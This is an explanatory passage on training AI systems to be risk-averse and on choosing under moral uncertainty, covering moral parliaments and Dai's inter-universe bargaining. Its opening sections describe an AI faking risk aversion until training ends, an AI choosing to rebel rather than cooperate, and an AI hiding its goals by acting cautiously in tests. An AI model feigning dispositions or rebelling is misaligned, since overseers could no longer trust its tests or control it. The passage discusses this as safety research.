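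An AI that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be risk-averse until training ended. Thornley and MacAskill think an AI is less likely to fake risk aversion than more complicated goals, because it could learn risk aversion before it understood its situation well enough to pretend. They cite an experiment in which a single pass through 32 examples made OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. They also argue that training for risk aversion leaves more room for error. There may be only one way to want to follow instructions and countless other goals that would produce the same behaviour in training, but many of those goals are tolerable in an AI that is sufficiently risk-averse. They admit that all of this is speculative.

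### Generalisation from small stakes to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) reported the first direct test in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained small language models to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, with prizes of up to $100, then offered them hypothetical choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In these choices, an option called "Cooperate" had a higher chance of a modest payoff, and a riskier option represented rebellion. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

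| Training method | How it works | Rate of choosing "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model imitates worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions two or more options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

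The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. They also trained a separate model to score reasoning, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6 per cent of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk aversion can carry over to vastly larger stakes, but not yet consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. A system with a 70 per cent chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities to rebel would cooperate every time in only about 3 per cent of cases.

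A model can score highly on this test without having learned the CARA curve. One of the medium-stakes questions offers a choice between an 86 per cent chance of $28,000 and a 78 per cent chance of $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise in both cases. With α at 0.01, the possible loss matters so much that the AI should take the first option, which makes it less likely. A model could get questions like this right by picking the option with the lowest chance of the worst outcome. That rule might be good enough for making deals, but it would also favour petty theft.

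In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a general disposition without using questions of this kind. They wrote twelve short "constitutions" that describe a risk-averse character in the first person and specify the CARA curve with α at 0.01. They put a constitution in the instructions of one copy of a model (the teacher) and trained a second copy (the student), which did not see the constitution, to respond as the teacher would. The training used 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to emergency response, and left out menus of two options with numerical odds. They did this with two sizes of Google's Gemma and two of Qwen, and compared the students with models trained directly on low-stakes gambles.

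The students were competitive with the directly trained models on the original kind of question, even though they had not seen its format, though the Gemma students came much closer to their teachers than the Qwen students did. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger piece of work, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking the model to act through a software tool. For the two Qwen models, the best students made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on these versions, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the directly trained models. For Gemma, the directly trained models did as well as the students or better.

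When the researchers removed the menu and asked the models to allocate money freely, the directly trained models often kept to the format they had learned and put the entire budget on the gamble. This suggests that they had partly learned how to answer a type of question. Character training also had faults. It made the larger Gemma student too cautious in every case close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent, and it made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Small changes in wording also mattered. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than instructions for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the models less cooperative.

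### The risk attitudes of existing models

Training for risk aversion would start from the attitudes to risk that models already have. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest makes them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2 to 8 per cent in its appetite for risk.

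Yet newer models are also moving towards risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens. They varied the guaranteed number to find each model's certainty equivalent, the number it valued as much as the gamble. The average was 7.57 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models simply calculate the expected value. Results from older models support this, since those models were closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or see all the options at once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the newest models, as it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context.

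The results were different in another experiment, where Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with average payouts from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble was equally likely to pay half or one and a half times its average. The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, while two smaller models with openly available weights stayed close to risk-neutral.

| Model | Risk premium at $10, as a share of the average | Risk premium at $10 million |
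|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |

This effect is in the right direction for the proposal but far too small. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would have a risk premium of about 1 per cent at $10 and almost 50 per cent at $10 million. Even with α = 0.000001, its premium at $10 million would be 43 per cent. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would have a premium of 13 per cent at every level. At the highest stakes, the frontier models are therefore closer to the logarithmic agent, which might demand a large part of the universe to cooperate. Qwen3-8B is nearly risk-neutral, which also fits the fact that it cooperated 2 per cent of the time before Zhang and colleagues trained it.

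### What answers to hypothetical gambles can show

Answers to invented gambles can show whether a model responds to odds and stakes in a regular way, and whether training changes its responses in cases it has not seen. They can also show how a model's choices differ between situations, and a developer who measured only one situation could easily mispredict the others. When the tokens had no consequences, Claude Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens would determine something else, such as computing power or money for a person, eighteen of the twenty reliable changes were towards caution.

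Some patterns in models' risk attitudes do hold across tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models simulated tasks in flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money. Before each model acted, they asked it how dangerous the situation was, to distinguish models that accept danger from models that fail to notice it. Five of the six kept nearly the same ranking for caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. But none of the tasks involved resources for the model itself, so the stable ranking is only weak evidence of what payment a model would accept.

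A model's cautious answers, like a person's, don't show why it is cautious, and a model might also be imitating cautious people in its training data. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites studies in which language models appear to overweight some probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains, as people do. The reason for the caution matters because the payment calculations assume a particular utility curve. An AI that was merely averse to losses might accept a gamble with a small chance of winning the universe's resources if it thought it had little to lose.

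The biggest gap is between how a model answers questions about lotteries and how it behaves as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues say there is no guarantee that the answers predict the behaviour. They also tested only even odds, though small chances of extreme outcomes may matter most for safety. A model can also recognise that a prize is invented. Real payments would make the test more realistic, but only at stakes that researchers could afford to lose, and an AI that was hiding its goals could choose cautiously in every such test.

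## Choosing when unsure which view is right

A developer can try to give an AI system a particular utility curve, but people who want to do good can't choose how moral value depends on resources. The arguments for linear and bounded views leave enough doubt that someone might reasonably give some credence to each. The obvious way to choose between options is then to treat the views like the outcomes of a gamble, multiplying the value each view gives an option by one's credence in that view and adding up the results.

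Adding up values across views works only if the values are on one scale, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply one. Multiplying all of a view's values by a million leaves its rankings unchanged but gives it a million times as much weight in the sum.

To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a person who gives a credence of one third to each of three utilitarian views. Two of the views are bounded and agree about every outcome at least as good as extinction, but only one of them limits how bad an outcome can be.

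| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. This person would therefore give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 54 per cent chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, but not for a 53 per cent chance. That looks like a sensible compromise, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, and nothing in the views themselves supports this assumption.

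### How the choice of scale changes the ranking

Suppose the same person must choose between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst feasible future. On the linear view, the upside-focused option has the higher expected value (0.60 against 0.05). The safety-focused option has the higher expected value on both the view bounded above and below (0.77 against 0.60) and the view bounded only above (0.77 against −999.3).

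The next table shows the averages when the three views agree on different things. Extinction is 0 in every row. The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

| What sets the common scale | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
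| Gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Comparing the views in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the view bounded only above determines the ranking because it assigns such a low value to its worst future. In the second and third rows, that view's numbers are divided by about 10,000, and the ranking reverses.

For the last row, MacAskill and Moorhouse look for something each pair of views has in common. The linear view and the view bounded only above both count bad things linearly, so it seems natural to give the worst future a value of −10,000 on both. The two bounded views treat good things alike, so the best future can keep its value of 1 on both. The linear view then gives the best future a value of 10,000 and common-sense utopia a value of 1. All three views now roughly agree about common-sense utopia, but the best future is worth 10,000 times as much on the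 linear view as on the other two. The person who required a 54 per cent chance of the best future to give up common-sense utopia should now accept a 0.03 per cent chance.

This method treats a bounded view as one on which later goods count for less than a linear view implies. One could instead match the two views at the top of the scale and treat the bounded view as one on which the first goods count for more. Comparing bad outcomes supports the first reading, but only for someone who accepts that a view with an upper limit on goods can agree with a linear view about how much bads matter.

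Another method, variance normalisation, rescales each view's values to have the same spread across some fixed probability distribution over outcomes. The aim is for no view, in general, to have more at stake than another. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, the two options are almost equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. But the result depends on the distribution. If all four outcomes in the first table are equally likely, the upside-focused option wins. If the probabilities from best to worst are 10, 40, 49.9 and 0.1 per cent, the safety-focused option wins, because the less likely the worst future is, the less this method shrinks the values of the view on which that future is so terrible.

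MacAskill and Moorhouse reject all methods that fix the scale by the best or worst feasible futures, because those futures depend on how large the reachable universe is. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone was then choosing between two charitable projects, each with effects of a known size. On a linear view, this discovery makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. Keeping that future's value at 1 means dividing each project's value by the same factor, while the values on a bounded view hardly change. The linear view would therefore lose nearly all its influence over the choice. This is a strong objection, since the discovery changes neither the projects nor the evidence for the view.

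They find two methods more plausible, variance normalisation and pairwise comparison. Under both, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. They tentatively conclude that linear views should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction.

The reason is easiest to see if the views agree about small amounts of good. Let x be the number of star systems put to ideal use, and let p be someone's credence in a linear view, with the rest in a bounded view. The expected value is then

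p·x + (1 − p)·(1 − e^(−x)).

The second term cannot exceed 1, so when x is large the expression is almost a straight line with slope p. Someone who is 99 per cent confident in the bounded view therefore still ranks gambles on galaxies almost exactly as a convinced total utilitarian would. In the earlier choice between one star system for sure and a 0.001 per cent chance of all 10²², a credence of one in 10¹⁷ in the linear view is enough to make the gamble the better choice.

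### Whether this is fanaticism again

A method that lets a credence of one in 10¹⁷ determine the choice looks a lot like fanaticism, with an improbable theory in place of an improbable prize. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that the problem is the same but harder to solve when the uncertainty is about moral theories. Baker's target is the rule that people should maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended in a 2020 book. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the moral reasons to choose it if that theory is true.

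In one of Baker's examples, a moderate theory gives one act a score of 10 and another a score of 5. A fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. For someone with a credence of 0.99999 in the moderate theory, the first act has an expected score of about 10 and the second about 15, so the rule recommends the second act even though they are almost certain it is the wrong one.

Following the linear view isn't always fanatical in this sense. Someone with a credence of one third in the linear view who follows it in decisions about distant galaxies, where the stakes are highest on that view, isn't acting on a remote possibility. The problem is that expected choiceworthiness sets no threshold below which a credence is too small to matter.

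Many decision theorists would respond to fanaticism about prizes by capping utility. Baker points out that one can't cap the stakes of every moral theory, because some theories, such as total utilitarianism, have unlimited stakes, and a person who is uncertain about ethics can't rule them all out. Buchak's rule doesn't help, since it only changes how high the stakes have to be for fanaticism to arise, as it did with prizes.

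A more promising reply applies a bounded, concave utility function to choiceworthiness. With the function 100·tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100, the first act in Baker's example scores 9.97 and the second about 5. But suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in a theory that favors one act by 100,000 units and 0.51 in a theory that favors another act by 10,000. The function converts both amounts to almost exactly 100, so the act favored by the second theory scores higher, although Baker thinks the act favored by the first should.

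The person may also be uncertain whether to be cautious about choiceworthiness. If they weigh the cautious and risk-neutral rules by expected value, far more is at stake under the risk-neutral rule whenever far more is at stake under a fanatical theory, so the same problem arises in choosing between the rules. Baker suggests that they might avoid this by holding that the correct decision theory applies to people whether or not they are sure of it. There would then be no further rule for weighing decision theories against each other.

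Perhaps we could ignore theories we know are false, as most people would ignore a mugger who claims godlike powers. Baker replies that nobody knows total utilitarianism is false. Besides, for any theory there is another that ranks everything the same way, for the same reasons, but says that everything matters k times as much. It is hard to see what evidence could count against the second theory and not the first. If someone thinks each tenfold increase in the stakes makes a theory a tenth as likely, then each version contributes as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game.

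Finally, one can normalise theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. Baker objects that this ignores differences in the stakes. A person might be torn between Peter Singer's view that the affluent must give away a great deal and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that advises everyone to take it easy. It seems that Singer's view should get more of this person's time and money, because much more depends on it if it is true.

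Baker concludes that expected choiceworthiness looks less plausible than rivals that aren't fanatical. One rival is to act on the theory in which one has the most credence, but which theory that is depends on how one divides them up. Someone with 30 per cent credence in a linear view and 10 per cent in each of seven bounded views with different limits would act on the linear view, despite thinking that value probably has a limit.

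### A parliament of moral views

Another rival treats moral uncertainty as a negotiation. Bostrom and Ord proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post, describes a way to stop a bare majority from controlling everything. The delegates act as though the parliament will pick an action at random, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the parliament actually always takes the action with the most votes. Even a small group of delegates then has votes worth bargaining for, and it can get its way on the issues it considers most important.

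Suppose 30 per cent of the delegates hold a linear view and 70 per cent think common-sense utopia has nearly all the value a future could have. They have to decide how to use the solar system and how to use the distant galaxies. If they don't bargain, the linear delegates think they have a 30 per cent chance of getting their way on the galaxies, and the others think they have a 70 per cent chance of getting theirs on the solar system. If they swap votes, each group gets its way on the issue it cares about. The swap is like moral trade between people, but it happens within one person's deliberation.

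The parliament doesn't need a common scale, because multiplying a view's values by a million doesn't change which bargains its delegates would accept. It also avoids the fanaticism of expected choiceworthiness, because a theory with a credence of one in 10¹⁷ gets almost no delegates, however high the stakes would be if it were true.

### Trading influence between universes

In 2014 Wei Dai pointed out that the delegates could also bet on what the universe is like, and that linear views could lose most of their influence as a result. He returned to the argument in 2018 in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*.

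Suppose a donor with $1 million gives equal credence to a linear view and a bounded view. They don't yet know whether the universe is small or a million times larger, and they consider the two equally likely. The bounded view counts only good done nearby, so it doesn't become locally linear in the large universe, and a dollar spent as it recommends does one unit of good in either universe. On the linear view, a dollar spent on the long-term future does one unit of good in the small universe and a million units in the large one.

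| | Linear view's budget if the universe is small | Linear view's budget if it is large | Expected good on the bounded view | Expected good on the linear view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $500,000 | $500,000 | 500,000 | 250 billion |
| Deal | $0 | $750,000 | 625,000 | 375 billion |

Both groups of delegates prefer the deal, and Nash's bargaining solution selects it. If the donor then learns that the universe is small, the whole $1 million goes to the bounded view's projects, even though the donor's confidence in the linear view has not changed.

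Dai thought we might be in the donor's position. People once believed that the universe might support unlimited computation, but by 2014 the best guess was a limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations. A total utilitarian who knew only the older physics would have traded influence in a universe like ours for influence in an unlimited one. So perhaps we should act as though the linear part of our moral outlook had made that trade, and care less about the resources of distant galaxies.

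MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this reasoning in a footnote, as one way to resist their conclusion that linear views should have the most influence. Dai's version makes the linear view lose influence when we learn that the universe is small, whereas scaling by the best feasible future makes it lose influence when we learn that the universe is large. Dai's version is easier to accept, because a linear view has less at stake in a small universe.

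However, Dai presented the argument as a puzzle. He still cared about the galaxies afterwards, and he became more sceptical of moral parliaments. But a parliament that forbids such deals ends up with the first row of the table, which both views rank below the second.

### People with more and less influence

Larks, a writer cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse, extends the argument from universes of different sizes to people with different amounts of power. Suppose nobody knows yet how influential they will be. On a view concerned with whether each person keeps moral rules, an ordinary person's conduct matters as much as a president's, but on a view that adds up everyone's welfare, the president's matters far more.

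Larks supposes that influence follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people have much more than the rest. The least influential 75 per cent of people then account for 75 per cent of what matters on the rule-based view but only about 38 per cent on the welfare-based view. If the rule-based view guides those people and the welfare-based view guides everyone else, each view guides people who account for more than half of what matters on it (75 per cent for the rule-based view and about 62 per cent for the welfare-based view). On an intermediate view, where a person's importance grows with the square root of their influence, the less influential group accounts for about 57 per cent of what matters.

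The calculation implies that ordinary people should mostly keep their promises and tell the truth, while leaders should maximise total welfare and pay little attention to their own moral violations. This conclusion is hard to accept. The calculation leaves out that powerful people can do the most damage by breaking rules, so a welfare-based view might also imply that they should follow rules strictly.

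Larks also notes that linear views might not have the most influence in the largest universes. If value grew exponentially with resources on some view, its delegates would outbid the linear ones there, just as the linear delegates outbid the bounded ones. Linear views could then have the most influence in medium-sized universes.

### Whether an imaginary deal can bind

In Dai's original example, a total utilitarian agrees to give an egoist $1 million if the universe turns out to be limited, and the egoist agrees to give the utilitarian $100,000 if it turns out to be vast. If they sign a contract, whoever is owed money can fairly demand it. But nobody signed a contract for the linear part of our moral outlook. A homeowner who would gladly have bought fire insurance but didn't can't make a claim after a fire. The linear view is in an even worse position, because the large universe in which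 it would have gained from the bargain may not exist.

A defender can appeal to updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Such an agent keeps to deals it would have made beforehand. Dai took this reasoning seriously but didn't treat it as decisive, since the theory might be wrong and nobody had worked out how it applies to people. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he accepts that it may not persuade a total utilitarian.

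Even someone who accepts the theory has to decide what the imagined delegates believed. In the donor's case, suppose they gave the large universe a probability of only one in 1,000. The bounded delegates would then sell their entire $500,000 share of that universe for anything above about $500 in the small one, and the linear delegates would pay up to the full $500,000 for it. Nash's solution would still leave the linear view with nothing in the small universe, but if the linear delegates bargained harder, they could keep almost half of the budget there. So the argument supports some loss of influence for linear views in a small universe, but how much depends on the probability the delegates assigned before anyone knew any physics and on the outcome of an imagined negotiation.

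One reply to Dai's puzzle, from an online discussion, is that a person should honour only the deals their delegates would have made knowing everything the person knows now. Delegates who knew that the universe was small would have had nothing to trade, so the linear view would keep its half of the budget. The person then avoids acting on outdated evidence but loses the gains from trade, because delegates who expect the person to reason this way can't make the deal.

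The donor may also change their mind about ethics, which complicates the bargain. If they later become 90 per cent confident in the linear view, it would be odd to keep spending everything on the bounded view's projects because of a deal made when they thought the two views equally likely. The delegates could include terms for this in the original deal, but they would then have to bargain over every way the donor's moral beliefs might change.

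### Whether linear views have a stake in larger universes

The deal requires the donor to know whether the universe is large or small, and nobody is certain that it is small. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that current cosmology is wrong and that 10¹⁸ times more resources are available than we think. On a linear view, that possibility has about a trillion times as much expected value as the case we expect. The linear delegates would keep control of any decision that matters mainly if the universe is large, such as whether to preserve the ability to use newly discovered resources, and could leave other decisions to the bounded view. Larks expects that moral theories making such deals would agree to spend heavily on physics to find out how large the universe is.

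In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai gives another reason for the delegates of linear views not to hand over the resources of this universe. Computers in much richer universes may be simulating ours. If so, our descendants might be able to affect those universes, for example if they exploit a software flaw or if altruistic simulators let them out of the simulation. Beings there might also predict our decisions and respond to them without running a simulation. On a linear view, far more could then be at stake here than the size of our universe suggests, and the view's delegates would want some of our resources to find out whether it is.

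Dai isn't sure whether this amounts to acting on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. He doesn't recommend trying to escape from a simulation now, since a mistake in such abstract reasoning could waste more value than our whole universe contains. He wants civilisation to become better at philosophy first, with the help of AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical errors.

If other universes exist, linear views could also gain something in return for giving up influence in this one. *Universes can specialize*, an online post from April 2026, argues that each universe should produce whatever it is comparatively good at. Suppose people in one universe value only widgets but can make either one widget or ten diamonds with the same resources, while people in another value only diamonds but can make either one diamond or ten widgets. If each group makes what the other values, there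 are ten widgets and ten diamonds instead of one of each. Nothing moves between the universes, so both groups must care about what exists in places they can never visit. Each group would also need to simulate the other to learn what it values and whether it would cooperate.

According to *Universes can specialize*, a person with linear values should then expect most of our universe to be used for whatever it makes unusually well, and most of what they value to exist elsewhere. Universes that are neither huge nor especially productive might mainly serve preferences that don't grow with scale, such as a wish for one whole small universe to be arranged in a particular way. This resembles Dai's conclusion but doesn't depend on a bargain between one person's different views.

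A commenter on *Universes can specialize* objects that nothing we do can change what another universe produces, so making diamonds only leaves us with fewer widgets. The post's defence is that anyone who can predict our choice will respond to the kind of agent we are, and that by choosing to cooperate we make it true that they predicted cooperation. Someone who thinks only an act's causal effects matter will reject this defence. Someone who accepts it can still have reason to keep to the trade after learning which universe they are in, because the other party still exists and may be doing its share.
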